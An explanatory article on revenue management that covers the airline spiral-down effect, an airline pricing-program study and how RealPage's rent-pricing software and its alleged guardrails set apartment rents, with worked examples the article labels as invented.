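Suppose 90 people want to fly on a plane with 100 seats, again at fares of $100 and $300. Twenty of them always buy a full-fare ticket, perhaps because they need a refundable one. The other 70 book earlier and would pay $300 if they had to, but buy a discount ticket if one is available. The program protects as many seats as it sold at full fare on the previous flight, and it starts by protecting 80.

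On the first flight, 20 of the flexible travelers get discount tickets. The other 50 pay full fare, as do the 20 travelers who always would. The program records 70 full-fare sales, ten fewer than the number of seats it protected, so it puts ten more discount tickets on sale for the next flight. Ten more flexible travelers buy those tickets instead of paying full fare, and full-fare sales drop to 60.

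| Flight | Seats protected | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 70 | $23,000 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 60 | $21,000 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 50 | $19,000 |
| 6 | 30 | 70 | 20 | $13,000 |

The same 90 people want to fly every time, but an analyst watching the numbers would think business travel was declining. After the sixth flight, the program correctly forecasts 20 full-fare passengers, but the airline earns $10,000 less per flight than when it started.

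In the spiral-down effect, wrong assumptions about customers make full-fare sales, protected seats and revenue fall over time. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analyzed it mathematically in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*. Practitioners had already noticed it, and other researchers had reproduced it in simulations in 2001.

Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulate a harsher case in an earlier conference version of the paper. A flight has 100 seats, and the discount fare is 70 percent of the full fare. Three groups of about 50 people each arrive in turn: travelers who will only buy a discount ticket, flexible travelers, and travelers who will only buy a full-fare ticket. The best policy protects 95 seats. The airline's model wrongly assumes that there are no flexible travelers. If the airline never updated the model, it would protect 70 seats,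 which is a mediocre choice. When the airline instead keeps updating the model from its own sales, protection falls to the worst possible level, and the airline sells practically every seat at the discount.

Kleywegt and colleagues show that the spiral can occur even if the airline counts the full-fare customers it turned away. To prevent it, the airline needs a model of what customers do when the cheaper ticket is gone.

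Passengers gain from the first spiral, because the same 90 people fly and pay $10,000 less in total. In the second, the travelers who book last find the plane full, even though they would have paid the most. An error that costs the airline money can therefore either help or hurt its customers.

### Inside a large American airline

An airline's analysts can see that fares are too low and try to correct them. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) examines this process in unusual detail. A large, unnamed US airline gave the researchers two years of internal records on 470 domestic routes and nearly 300,000 flights, including bookings, searches on the airline's website, demand forecasts and the code of the pricing program.

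Three departments supply the program's inputs. One decides where to fly and with how many seats, the pricing department sets the possible fares, and the revenue management department forecasts demand. The program then uses a version of EMSR to decide how many seats to sell at each fare.

The program, whose code has hardly changed in 25 years, is much simpler than the industry's reputation suggests. It prices every flight separately, as though nobody would switch to the airline's next departure or to a competitor, and it has no data on rivals' fares. It treats all future demand as if it came in a single later period, although it runs again the next day and can revise its decisions.

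The departments' inputs are also inconsistent. In 98 percent of cases, demand was inelastic at the lowest fare on the menu according to the airline's own demand models, so a higher fare would have brought in more revenue. A program that calculated the price that maximizes revenue would never offer such a fare. Littlewood's rule and its descendants depend only on whether seats are likely to run out, and when they aren't, the airline's program offers the cheapest fare.

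The revenue management analysts knew this. They couldn't change the menu or the code, so they exaggerated their forecasts. A higher forecast of late passengers makes the program protect more seats for them and stop selling the cheapest tickets sooner. The forecasts averaged 15 percent above actual demand, with the gap shrinking from nearly 25 percent three months before departure to 8 percent near the end. Even so, 38 percent of flights had fares at which the airline's models showed inelastic demand.

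Hortaçsu and colleagues tested two possible fixes: cleaning up the fare menu and telling the analysts to forecast honestly. They ran the airline's code on simulated flights, using their own demand estimates for 39 routes where no other airline flew nonstop.

Removing the fares that looked too low reduced revenue by 5 percent, ticket sales by almost a quarter, and leisure travelers' surplus by 40 percent. The demand models that marked those fares as too low were wrong, partly because they left out other flights. Less exaggerated forecasts also reduced revenue. Exaggerating them over 50 percent more would have raised revenue, but by less than 1 percent. Each department was trying to make the airline money and was doing roughly the best it could given what the others did.

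To estimate the losses from the whole arrangement, the researchers compared it with an ideal program that forecasts accurately, accounts for passengers switching between the airline's flights and plans for later price changes. They could do this only for routes with one or two flights a day because larger problems were too big to compute. In the table, 100 represents the airline's actual practice.

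| Outcome | Actual practice | Ideal program |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 114.3 |
| Tickets sold | 100 | 97.8 |
| Leisure travelers' surplus | 100 | 108.1 |
| Business travelers' surplus | 100 | 76.7 |
| Total welfare | 100 | 94.3 |

The ideal program would earn the airline 14 percent more, but total welfare would fall by almost 6 percent. Leisure travelers would do better, because exaggerated forecasts keep early fares too high. Late business travelers would do much worse, because the ideal program would set their fares according to how much they are willing to pay. According to the abstract of the 2024 published version, a single, fully rational decision-maker would also produce lower welfare than the airline's actual practice.

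So software that better serves the airline's goals can widen the gap between the airline's interests and everyone else's. The result comes from a simulation of routes with little competition, and the 14 percent figure excludes the cost of building such a program and reorganizing the company around it. No airline could run the program across a whole network.

### Who gains when fares change

Williams estimated that changing fares raised total welfare by 1 percent compared with charging a single fare. The study of the anonymous airline instead compares two ways of changing fares.

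Without access to an airline's internal data, Williams counted a seat as sold when it changed from available to occupied on the airline's online seat map. Most routes in the sample were flown by Alaska Airlines, and some by JetBlue and Delta. Fares typically doubled in the last 60 days before departure.

Changing fares earns airlines more for two reasons. They can charge more as the mix of customers shifts toward business travelers, and they can react when a flight is selling faster or slower than expected. Williams estimates that the first accounts for two thirds of the extra revenue and the second for the rest. Reacting to sales matters mostly when departure is over three weeks away and the airline still knows little about how full the flight will be.

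The reason for a fare change affects welfare. Raising the fare on a flight that is filling up fast saves seats for people who may need them more, and cutting it on a slow flight fills seats that would otherwise be empty. Raising a fare because the remaining customers have no choice mainly transfers money from them to the airline, and some of them will stay home.

There is serious doubt about how reliable Williams's 1 percent is. To infer how travelers respond to prices, Williams assumed that airlines set the fares that maximize their revenue. Hortaçsu and colleagues, who include Williams, later tested that assumption on the anonymous airline's data. They estimated that a 1 percent increase in fares loses about 1 percent of customers without the assumption and close to 4 percent with it. The assumption also made the model understate how much passengers valued their flights. They didn't recalculate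 the earlier result, so it isn't clear whether a correction would make Williams's 1 percent larger, smaller or negative.

In the same records, about 62 percent of ticket buyers would have paid less if they had bought a week earlier, and only 8 percent would have saved money by waiting.

Most research on airline pricing and welfare has left out competition, as *Flying into uncharted territory* points out in its account of newer work by Williams and others. This matters because an airline that holds seats back can lose early customers to a rival that doesn't. In *Dynamic Price Competition*, Betancourt, Hortaçsu and colleagues model airlines whose profits depend on how many seats they and their rivals have left. They find that competition can make airlines sell seats too quickly, a problem they call the Bertrand scarcity trap. Early buyers then take seats that later travelers would have valued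 more. On such a route, holding back more capacity could be better for society.

### AI pricing of extras

The anonymous airline's program ignored baggage fees, upgrades and all other revenue except fares, and so did a commercial program that Lufthansa, Etihad and several other airlines used. An airline might therefore refuse a $100 fare from a passenger who would have spent another $60 on bags.

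More recent work applies machine learning to pricing the extras. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) describes a live pilot in which an airline priced them with a new method for several months. Older systems decide how many seats to sell at fares that staff have already chosen, whereas this method chooses the price. It uses past sales to estimate what customers would have done at prices they weren't offered, then turns the results into a branching set of rules that people can read.

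The airline's earlier decisions shaped the sales data used to estimate those responses, a problem related to the one behind the spiral-down effect. If an airline had charged more for bags in holiday weeks, its records would show high prices alongside high sales. A program that didn't account for holiday demand would estimate that higher prices don't deter customers, and would raise the price in quiet weeks too.

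*Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* also notes that regulatory scrutiny and fairness concerns constrain this kind of pricing. The welfare case for a high price is often weaker for extras than for seats. A high fare can save a scarce seat for someone who needs it more, but few planes run out of room for checked bags.

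## How an apartment pricing program sets a rent each night

Until the early 2000s, on-site leasing staff usually set apartment rents after phoning nearby buildings to ask what they charged. The people who replaced this routine with software had learned pricing from airlines and hotels.

### From Hyatt and Alaska Airlines to apartments

In 1999 the apartment company Archstone asked Talus Solutions, which sold pricing software to hotels, whether its methods could work for apartments. Archstone's chief information officer had spent 17 years at Hyatt, a Talus customer. Talus built a pricing program called LRO, and Archstone installed it across its buildings in November 2001, according to *The bottom line on revenue management*, a history of the early systems published in the apartment trade magazine Yield PRO.

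Jennifer Nevitt, a marketing consultant, was developing the first version of YieldStar in 2000. The landlord Camden acquired it and sold it to RealPage in 2002. Two years later RealPage bought a pricing engine from Jeffrey Roper, another Talus veteran, and combined the two. Roper had been director of revenue management at Alaska Airlines when the big carriers began developing price-setting software in the 1980s. The news organization ProPublica reported in a 2022 investigation of YieldStar that Alaska and seven other airlines later settled federal price-fixing cases over software they shared.

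An early version of YieldStar recommended raising rents at some Camden townhouses in Houston while construction had closed the street outside, although the leasing staff had wanted to offer a discount. A consultant on the project told ProPublica that the townhouses rented for significantly more than the staff had expected.

Talus had predicted that LRO would raise a landlord's annual revenue by 4 to 6 percent. By early 2007, Camden, which used YieldStar, and Equity Residential, which used LRO, were reporting gains of 1 to 2 percent in net operating income, which is revenue minus operating costs. Landlords often tried the software in a few buildings and compared them with similar buildings where they set rents the old way. The main measure in LRO's standard trial was revenue billed per unit, so a landlord could judge the trial a success without considering its effect on tenants.

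RealPage agreed to buy LRO for $300 million in February 2017, when LRO was pricing more than 1.5 million apartments, according to GlobeSt's *RealPage Adds LRO to Analytics Platform* (2017). RealPage's own software priced about as many. The Justice Department reviewed the purchase for months before allowing it.

AIRM followed in February 2020. RealPage's *Introducing AI Revenue Management* (2021), a sales brochure, describes it as combining the best of YieldStar and LRO with better forecasting. The Department of Justice says AIRM uses much of YieldStar's code. RealPage planned to retire both older programs by the end of 2024, but the government still listed all three as current products in November 2025.

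About 15 percent of American apartments had pricing software in 2011, according to a report that Calder-Wang and Kim cite. In the two researchers' own data, which lean toward large, professionally run buildings, adopters managed 34 percent of apartments by 2019. They calculate from RealPage's disclosures that YieldStar and AIRM priced about 2.7 million apartments in 2023 and LRO about 1.5 million, together roughly a tenth of all rentals in American metropolitan areas. A RealPage sales representative gave a higher total that year, 4.8 million. Use varies a lot by neighborhood. In the local markets that the government chose for its complaint, the share of apartments using YieldStar or AIRM ranged from about 26 to 69 percent.

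### The nightly run

The government's complaint describes how AIRM and YieldStar worked as of January 2025. RealPage's settlement has since restricted the use of rivals' nonpublic data, so some of the steps have had to change.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the landlord can see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (AIRM only) | Millions of leases and applications from many landlords | Parameters for predicting supply and demand | Nothing for a single building, since clients share the parameters |
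| Choosing peers | Location, floor plans and rents of other buildings | A list of comparable buildings | Sees the list and can request changes |
| Market range | Rents in the peers' signed leases | A lowest and a highest market rent | Sees the range on a chart |
| Forecast | The building's own leases and applications, sometimes other buildings' too | Expected vacancies and new leases | Sets how many apartments it wants leased |
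| Floor plan price | The forecast, the market range and an estimate of how renters respond to price | One recommended rent | Accepts it, keeps yesterday's rent or enters another |
| Price matrix | The floor plan price, amenities and lease end dates | A price for each apartment, start date and lease length | Chooses some settings, but not the threshold for expiration charges |

RealPage trained AIRM's models three or four times a year, not every night, on data that included signed leases, renewal applications and the cards that visitors fill out when they tour a building. Training produced numbers much like regression coefficients, which measure how strongly each factor affects a prediction. According to the Department of Justice, AIRM uses one model to predict whether a prospective tenant will apply for an apartment and two to predict whether a current tenant will renew. One of the renewal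 models runs before the landlord has approved a renewal offer, and the other takes the offered rent into account.

RealPage first looked for a building's peers within half a mile, then widened the search as needed. YieldStar normally stopped at 5 miles in cities and 10 in suburbs. It compared only floor plans with the same number of bedrooms. The resulting market range was based on effective rents, the amounts tenants paid after discounts, which a competitor can't look up. The landlord saw the top and bottom of the range but no individual rival's leases.

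In an invented example, a floor plan has 40 one-bedroom apartments, all occupied and renting for $1,700. Fifteen leases end in the next two months. If the model estimates that each of those tenants has a 60 percent chance of renewing, the expected number of vacancies is six. The landlord wants all 40 apartments leased, so the program's target is six new leases.

Each night the program compared actual leasing with the pace it had forecast. If the floor plan was behind or ahead, it recommended a different rent. To decide how different, it used a "market response curve", an estimate of how many leases the floor plan would sign at each possible rent. For the invented floor plan, the curve might look like this:

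| Monthly rent | Expected new leases |
|---|---|
| $1,650 | 8 |
| $1,700 | 7 |
| $1,750 | 6 |
| $1,800 | 5 |

At $1,700 the program forecasts seven renters for six apartments, so it can recommend $1,750 and all six will still fill. If renters were less sensitive to price, it could recommend a larger increase. RealPage told one client in training that its elasticity estimate could turn a $10 increase into a $50 one.

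The demand curve drew on leases at peer buildings as well as the landlord's own. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that outsiders don't know which elasticity the software used. It could have been how strongly renters responded to a change in one building's rent while its rivals held theirs fixed, or their much weaker response when all the software's users raised rents together.

The program could also recommend a new rent when leasing was exactly on target, if peers' rents had changed. Suppose peers' rents run from $1,500 to $1,900, which puts the $1,700 floor plan in the middle. If both ends of the range rise by $30, the program recommends $1,730 to keep the floor plan in the middle.

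AIRM and YieldStar priced each floor plan separately, just as the airline program priced each flight as though nobody would switch to the next one. RealPage testified that the price of a two-bedroom apartment had no influence on the price of a one-bedroom. Neither calculation therefore accounted for a renter who would take the two-bedroom if it cost only $100 more.

A manager reviewed the recommendation in the morning, or an auto-accept setting approved it if it fell within preset limits. The program then turned the floor plan price into a price for each apartment, adjusting for features such as a good view or an in-unit washer and for how long the apartment had been empty. It also gave landlords a market value for each feature, based partly on their competitors' data. If one apartment didn't rent, the landlord could reduce the charge for its view and leave the other 39 rents alone.

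The final output was a matrix with a price for every combination of move-in date and lease length. RealPage says in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (2022) that renters rarely had a choice beyond a 12-month lease before such software, and that landlords usually publish the matrix online. The government alleges that RealPage cautioned landlords not to show renters the matrix and told leasing staff to quote only the price matching the renter's dates.

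### Lease expiration management

If too many leases end in the same month, the landlord must find many tenants at once and may have to cut rents to do it. Twelve-month leases then bring the same apartments back onto the market together a year later. Both programs charged more for leases that would end in a crowded month, to spread out the end dates.

Suppose many of the invented building's leases already end next June. The program might offer a renter moving in this June $1,790 a month for a 12-month lease and $1,750 for 11 or 13 months. Someone with flexible plans can avoid the extra $40, but a teacher who needs to move when the school year ends probably can't.

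Spreading out the end dates may well reduce vacancies, which would help renters too. The program could also have steered people away from June by offering the 13-month lease for $1,720, but it never did. According to the complaint, expiration management could only add to a price, even when few leases were due to end in a given month. A RealPage employee said its purpose was to let landlords "remain in a position of pricing power."

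The program added the surcharge after the manager decided on the floor plan price, so rejecting the recommended price didn't remove it. If the manager changed the recommended $1,750 to $1,700, the 12-month lease would still cost $40 more than the 11-month one.

Landlords could also turn on a setting called market seasonality, which accounted for when competitors' leases would end. RealPage strongly recommended it, and one of the country's largest landlords used it at 98 percent of its properties. With the setting on, a landlord who overrode every recommendation would still have charged rents that depended partly on competitors' future vacancies. RealPage used nonpublic leases from the surrounding area to calculate the threshold that influenced when the surcharges began, and landlords couldn't change that threshold.

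### Borrowed histories

A new building has no past leases from which to estimate a response curve, and a floor plan with only a few apartments has too few, even in an old building. In these cases RealPage used leases from a similar property, called a "surrogate". The program used peers to determine market rents, and surrogates to help estimate how fast the building would lease and how renters would respond to a different rent.

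Surrogates were common. One of the largest landlords used them at more than 80 percent of its properties.

A poor match could cause the program to misprice a building. If a new building borrows its history from an established one whose tenants rarely leave, the program may underestimate how many renters a high rent will drive away. The government mainly objects that two competing buildings with the same surrogates would have similar response curves and so receive similar prices. RealPage could also use a "synthetic curve", which it drew without any lease data, but this would still push two competitors that shared the curve toward the same rent.

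### How LRO differed

Every week, LRO users gathered information about their competitors and typed it in. Donald Davidoff, who led LRO's development, told ProPublica that it used public market data and small, repeated price changes, and that it was designed this way to avoid concerns about collusion. But the data weren't always public. Yield PRO reported in its early history that property managers phoned their competitors each week for prices, and the Department of Justice says the information users entered has at times included nonpublic data.

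A few LRO users subscribed to a feature called AutoComp, which supplied competitors' rents and occupancy from RealPage's telephone surveys. But in a 2018 training presentation, RealPage told clients it couldn't simply fill in the rents of competitors who also used LRO, because that "could be considered price collusion."

Entering competitors' rents by hand gave landlords more control over the program's market data, but also more ways to make mistakes. An advertised rent may be out of date, and it leaves out private discounts and what tenants pay when they renew. YieldStar and AIRM collected those details automatically, which made their market data more accurate but also put them at the center of the antitrust case.

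### RealPage's account

RealPage says its software optimizes revenue for a whole property instead of maximizing the rent on any one apartment. An empty apartment earns nothing, so the program should cut the rent when a floor plan leases slowly. The company also says a property's own supply and demand are "much more important than a competitor's rents." In this account, the building's own data determine whether the rent should go up or down, and pooled market data then help determine by how much.

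RealPage published these statements in October 2022, the month of ProPublica's investigation, but their emphasis is much older. YieldStar's president told GlobeSt (2009) that the program put more weight on each property's internal dynamics and then looked at rent trends in comparable buildings. The government also says the program compares a building's leasing with that building's target, so the two sides agree on much of the sequence.

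RealPage says the software recommends an increase only when more renters will pay the higher price than there are apartments available. That claim is harder to reconcile with the complaint, which describes increases that simply follow the market. The 2009 interview also mentions trends at comparable properties as an input.

RealPage also says the software doesn't use the supply of apartments at other properties. As the government describes it, the market seasonality setting did use that supply. RealPage's promotional post *Don’t Miss This! Unveiling of “AIRM” AI Revenue Management at RealWorld* lists "competitor pricing and inventory" among the factors its method uses. This supports the government's version, though marketing copy can be imprecise.

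### Where occupancy counts

The landlord sets an occupancy goal through "sustainable capacity", the number of apartments it wants leased in each floor plan. RealPage says landlords can use their settings to aim for a nearly full building or to accept more vacancies for higher rents. A lot depends on this one setting. In early 2007, the chief executive of United Dominion, a landlord testing YieldStar, worried about choosing the number: "do I get the right occupancy guess?"

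The program treats the target as a constraint. It looks for the highest rent that meets the target and assigns no value to leases beyond it. If the landlord of the invented floor plan decides that 39 leased apartments are enough, the target falls from six new leases to five and the recommended rent rises from $1,750 to $1,800. A household willing to pay at most $1,750 goes elsewhere, and the fortieth apartment stays empty.

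Signing five leases at $1,800 instead of six at $1,750 initially costs the landlord $1,500 a month. But once every tenant pays the new rent, 39 apartments at $1,800 bring in $70,200 a month, $200 more than 40 at $1,750.

The program ignores current occupancy when it raises a rent only to keep up with peers or adds an expiration surcharge, which depends on how many leases will end in a future month. It accounts for vacancy only when it adjusts the rents of apartments that have been empty a long time. Some of the programs' guardrails could also lower the target or block a rent cut.

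The software could also change the landlord's own goal. In 2017 RealPage's chief executive, Steve Winn, told investors about a company with more than 40,000 apartments that had aimed for 97 or 98 percent occupancy in markets where it was a leader. After it began using YieldStar, it moved to 95 percent, which meant 20 to 30 more empty apartments in every 1,000, and Winn said its revenue rose by 3 to 4 percent.

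## Built-in rules that favored higher rents over occupancy

After AIRM or YieldStar calculated a rent for a floor plan, fixed rules called guardrails could change the number before a manager saw it. The Department of Justice describes four of these guardrails in its amended complaint and alleges that each one either raised the recommended rent or limited a cut.

| Guardrail | Trigger | What the program did | Effect on the recommended rent |
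|---|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | The calculated rent fell below the bottom of the peers' market range | Recommended nothing below that level | Blocked part or all of a cut |
| Revenue protection | Forecast demand was too low to meet the landlord's occupancy goal | Lowered the target number of leases | A smaller cut, or an increase |
| Sold-out mode | The floor plan reached its target, even if some apartments were empty | Recommended the highest rent among the peers | An increase, sometimes a large one |
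| Governor | The day's best rent would bring in less revenue than the day before | Recommended a recent average instead | A delayed or blocked cut |

RealPage settled without admitting any of this, and the settlement required it to change the rules. Its code isn't public, so outsiders don't know how far revenue protection lowered a target or how many days the governor averaged. Any worked example has to assume such details.

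### A hard floor and a soft ceiling

Neither program ever recommended a floor plan rent below the bottom of the peers' market range, but both could recommend one above the top. In the invented floor plan of 40 one-bedroom apartments, where peers' rents run from $1,500 to $1,900, either program could suggest $1,950 but not $1,450.

The complaint calls the floor a "smoothed" minimum. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Response in Opposition to Defendant RealPage's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes it as a blended average of competitors. If the program did blend several rents, some competitors may have been charging less than the floor.

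The floor may also have prevented a building from undercutting its rivals. The government says the range came from competitors' leases. If the building's own leases didn't count, the program could never recommend a rent below the bottom of its rivals' range, even for a building that had always been the cheapest in the area.

The floor applied only to the recommended rent. A manager could enter a lower rent, and the later adjustment for apartments that had been empty a long time might also lower an individual price.

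### Revenue protection

Suppose demand weakens over the winter. The floor plan's rent is already $1,500, the bottom of the range, and the landlord needs six new leases to fill all 40 apartments. The response curve, the program's estimate of how many leases it would sign at each rent, now looks like this:

| Monthly rent | Expected new leases | Monthly rent from new leases |
|---|---|---|
| $1,400 | 6 | $8,400 |
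| $1,450 | 5 | $7,250 |
| $1,500 | 4 | $6,000 |
| $1,550 | 3 | $4,650 |

Signing six leases would require a rent of $1,400, which is below the hard floor. At $1,500 the program forecasts only four leases, so revenue protection lowers the target from six to four. The program then selects $1,500 as the highest rent that will bring in four tenants. The floor plan is now on target, although two apartments will stay empty.

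If revenue protection lowered the target to three, the recommended rent would rise to $1,550, even though the landlord was already short of tenants.

The two people who go elsewhere would each have paid at least $1,400 a month. If a tenancy costs the landlord $400 a month, the empty apartments waste at least $2,000 of welfare a month, unless those two find homes they like as much.

The landlord may also lose money, depending on what the other 34 tenants pay. If their rents stay the same, the rule costs the landlord $2,400 a month, because six new leases at $1,400 bring in $8,400 and four at $1,500 bring in $6,000. But if every tenant eventually pays the new rent, the landlord earns $1,000 a month more with two apartments empty, because 38 apartments at $1,500 bring in $57,000 and 40 at $1,400 bring in $56,000.

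Lowering the target also makes sense if no realistic rent would fill the building. Suppose only four people are looking for a one-bedroom apartment, and all four would pay $1,500. Cutting the rent to $1,400 would cost the landlord $400 a month without filling another apartment.

This depends on the forecast being right, and a wrong one would be hard to spot. If the program keeps the rent at $1,500 and the landlord signs the four leases it predicted, the results don't show whether two more people would have rented at $1,400. In the spiral-down effect, an airline's sales records appear to confirm a bad forecast in much the same way.

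### Two landlords complain

In May 2022, a landlord complained that AIRM was recommending higher rents even though it projected too few leases. A RealPage employee explained to colleagues that this was "true revenue protection mode." The floor plan's rent was already near the bottom of its peer group. AIRM had found no rent above the market floor that would bring in the original number of leases, so it lowered that number and optimized the rent for the lower one.

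The landlord couldn't turn revenue protection off. RealPage's pricing advisor suggested reducing "sustainable capacity," the setting for how many apartments the landlord wanted leased. The Department of Justice points out that revenue protection was already doing much the same thing. The change would have lowered the landlord's goal to match the program's without filling the apartments. Anyone who later looked at the settings would have seen a low occupancy goal that the landlord appeared to have chosen.

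The landlord who told RealPage in June 2023 that its model was broken had run into the same rule. RealPage said that fewer leases at higher rents would bring in more money. It also explained that the program maximized revenue from "the leases we can statistically achieve" and excluded the additional leases that the landlord wanted but the model predicted it wouldn't get. RealPage acknowledged that revenue protection "may seem counterintuitive to leasing needs."

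A RealPage data scientist said that "the model really wants to reduce rent but is prevented from doing so," and named revenue protection as the cause.

This and what RealPage told the landlord could both be true, although they seem to conflict. The program's ordinary calculation might favor a lower rent, but once revenue protection lowers the target number of leases, the best rent for that smaller number is higher. If RealPage was describing only the later calculation, it didn't tell the landlord whether the building would have earned more without the rule.

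### Sold-out mode

The program could treat a floor plan as "sold out" while it still had empty apartments. Suppose the landlord of the invented floor plan wants 39 of the 40 apartments leased. Once the 39th tenant signs at $1,750, the program recommends $1,900 for the last apartment because that is the top of the peers' range. A renter who can afford $1,750 but not $1,900 can no longer rent it.

An earlier version of the rule recommended 95 percent of the highest rent the building had recently achieved for that floor plan. If that was $1,780, the recommendation for the last apartment would have been $1,691, slightly less than the previous tenant paid. In 2022 RealPage changed the rule to go "straight to 100% of comps," meaning the top rent among comparable buildings. In this example, the change raises the recommendation by $209 a month, to $1,900.

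A landlord has some reason to ask a high rent for the last apartment, just as an airline holds its last seats for passengers who will pay full fare. But how high the rent should be depends on how likely the landlord is to find a tenant who will pay it. According to the government, sold-out mode set the rent at the competitors' highest rent without accounting for that likelihood.

Sold-out mode could also have compounded the effect of revenue protection. If sold-out mode used the target that revenue protection had lowered, a floor plan with six vacancies and a new target of four would be "sold out" after the fourth lease. The rent would then jump to $1,900 with two apartments still empty during a weak winter. The government doesn't say whether the program worked this way.

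RealPage considered changing the new rule because it had caused large rent increases and made prices volatile. It isn't clear whether the company changed the rule before the settlement.

### The governor

The governor compared the revenue expected from the day's best rent with the previous day's revenue. If the new rent would bring in more, the program recommended it. If it would bring in less, the program recommended a recent average instead of the rent it had calculated as best that day.

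In the example below, the recommended rent has been $1,700 for three days. The example assumes that the governor applies whenever the best rent is lower than the previous day's recommendation, and that it averages the previous three days' rents. The result also depends on whether the program averages the rents it recommended or the rents it calculated before the governor changed them.

| Day | Calculated best rent | Recommendation if it averages past recommendations | Recommendation if it averages past calculations |
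|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,730 | $1,730 | $1,730 |
| 2 | $1,760 | $1,760 | $1,760 |
| 3 | $1,700 | $1,730 | $1,730 |
| 4 | $1,670 | $1,740 | $1,730 |
| 5 | $1,670 | $1,743 | $1,710 |
| 6 | $1,670 | $1,738 | $1,680 |
| 7 | $1,670 | $1,740 | $1,670 |
| 8 | $1,750 | $1,750 | $1,750 |

The program applies every rent increase immediately. If it averages past calculations, it makes the cut to $1,670 three days late. If it averages past recommendations instead, it never makes that cut, and it raises the recommended rent on day 4 as the best rent falls.

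Someone who signs on day 5 at $1,710 instead of $1,670 pays an extra $480 over a twelve-month lease.

AIRM sometimes capped a floor plan's rent increase at 5 percent, or $85 on a rent of $1,700. This cap, which the Department of Justice mentions only in a footnote, weakens the claim that every limit favored higher rents. However, it still allowed most of an ordinary increase, while the governor could replace even a small cut.

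### Peers 100 miles away

The floor and sold-out mode both depended on which buildings counted as peers. When a prominent client asked about the property whose peers were more than 100 miles away, RealPage answered that AIRM would have more difficulty recommending increases without those peers.

Suppose the invented building charges $1,700 and its true neighbors charge between $1,300 and $1,700. Replacing those neighbors in the comparison with distant buildings that charge $1,500 to $1,900 moves the building from the top of the range to the middle. It also raises the hard floor and the sold-out rent by $200 each, although nothing has changed for anyone looking for an apartment nearby.

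RealPage's True Comps tool, which finds comparable buildings for performance reports, gives a building two miles away a distance score of 56 percent and one eight miles away a score of 10 percent. RealPage also had an internal process for reviewing any proposed peer more than 15 miles away. If staff followed it, someone deliberately approved these peers.

RealPage explained its motive to the client, which is strong evidence about this property but doesn't show how often the company did the same elsewhere. The client could see the list and ask for changes, but a landlord who never looked would have had no reason to suspect that the market range came from another city.

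### Did landlords gain from the rules?

The guardrails may have done what landlords were paying for, at renters' expense. A building can earn more with some apartments empty, as in the example of 100 apartments, and RealPage told the landlord this in June 2023. RealPage also advertised its software as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price," even in a declining market.

Landlords seem to have valued the product as a whole. According to the Department of Justice, a prospective client asked RealPage in 2021 why AIRM cost three times as much as a competing program. A RealPage employee noted internally that several large landlords had chosen AIRM even when the competitor offered its program for free. Those landlords presumably didn't think AIRM lost them money, but they could have wanted it for its other features, such as its forecasts and market data, despite the guardrails.

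The other possibility is that the rules sometimes cost landlords revenue too, so the software served a goal its users hadn't asked for. The governor is the clearest case, because it took effect only when the program had calculated a better rent, and it led the program to recommend a different one. The data scientist's remark and the lack of an off switch also support this possibility. With a switch, landlords who wanted the extra revenue from vacancies could have left revenue protection on, and others could have turned it off.

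The two landlords' complaints show that they wanted lower rents or more tenants, but not that they would have earned more that way. A manager who has to explain empty apartments to an owner may care more about occupancy than revenue. The rent the program calculated as best could also be wrong, particularly if the calculation left out how a low rent today affects what current tenants will pay at renewal.

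Sold-out mode probably cost landlords little when they had chosen the target themselves and nearly all their units were rented. The hard floor and revenue protection could cost a landlord a lot in a weak market, especially if the landlord needed tenants quickly and its existing leases had months to run.

A landlord might lose from the floor on its own rents but gain from the floor on its rivals' rents. If the building across the street also follows the program's recommendations, it can't cut its rent below the floor to take tenants away. RealPage had a commercial interest in both buildings, which could explain why it would build in a rule that hurts a client in some months. That explanation fits its vice president's remark about the "greater good", but it is an inference about motive, and RealPage disputes the government's version of its purpose.

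### RealPage's reply

RealPage says its software quickly recommends a cut when renters won't pay a published rent, and that outperforming a weak market often means cutting rents to keep apartments occupied. That could often be true even with the alleged guardrails, since the software could recommend frequent cuts for floor plans priced well above the market floor and still block cuts where a building most needed them.

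In a statement before the government sued, RealPage (2024) said its software recommends rents "up, down, or no change" to suit each property's goals, and that customers may always reject the recommendations. It also said the software "never recommends that a customer withhold vacant units from the market." This could be literally true even if the government's account of revenue protection is entirely correct, because under that account the landlord still advertises every apartment, but at a rent the software predicts too few people will pay. The May 2022 advice to reduce sustainable capacity came from a RealPage employee, not from the software.

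In the same statement, RealPage says that properties using its software have lower vacancy rates than the national average. This bears on whether the software as a whole empties buildings, but it can't isolate the effect of the guardrails. RealPage's customers tend to run large, professionally managed buildings, which may differ from the average in many other ways. It would be more useful to compare the same buildings with the guardrails on and off.

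RealPage also says that nonpublic data about other properties has little effect on its recommendations, according to Bisnow's *RealPage Is Ready To Hit Back In The Fight Over Rent Pricing*. But on nights when the hard floor or sold-out mode took effect, peers' rents directly determined the recommendation. The overall effect depends on how often these rules applied, and the government gives no figure for that.

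Stephen Weissman, RealPage's lawyer, accused the government of "cherry-picking" quotes from executives, PYMNTS reported. One of the complaint's most prominent quotations gives his objection some support. RealPage told landlords that its software curbed their instinct to cut rents dramatically in a weak market, which the government presents as resistance to lower rents. But in the same sentence, RealPage promised that the software would curb their instinct to keep rents unchanged while losing tenants.

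In court, RealPage argued that the government had no facts showing that rents were higher than a competitive market would sustain, according to Bisnow's *RealPage Files Motion To Dismiss DOJ Antitrust Lawsuit*. The Department of Justice answered that it didn't need to prove a price increase at that stage, and that a floor based on competitors' rents itself stifles competition. This legal argument doesn't establish how much the guardrails added to rents.

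### Noise and caution

A pricing program may need guardrails for ordinary engineering reasons. A floor plan may sign only a few leases a month, so one quiet week can look like a collapse in demand. A data error could produce a rent that is far too low, and tenants might object if an apartment's price changed sharply from day to day. RealPage's concern about volatility in sold-out mode suggests that it took this last problem seriously.

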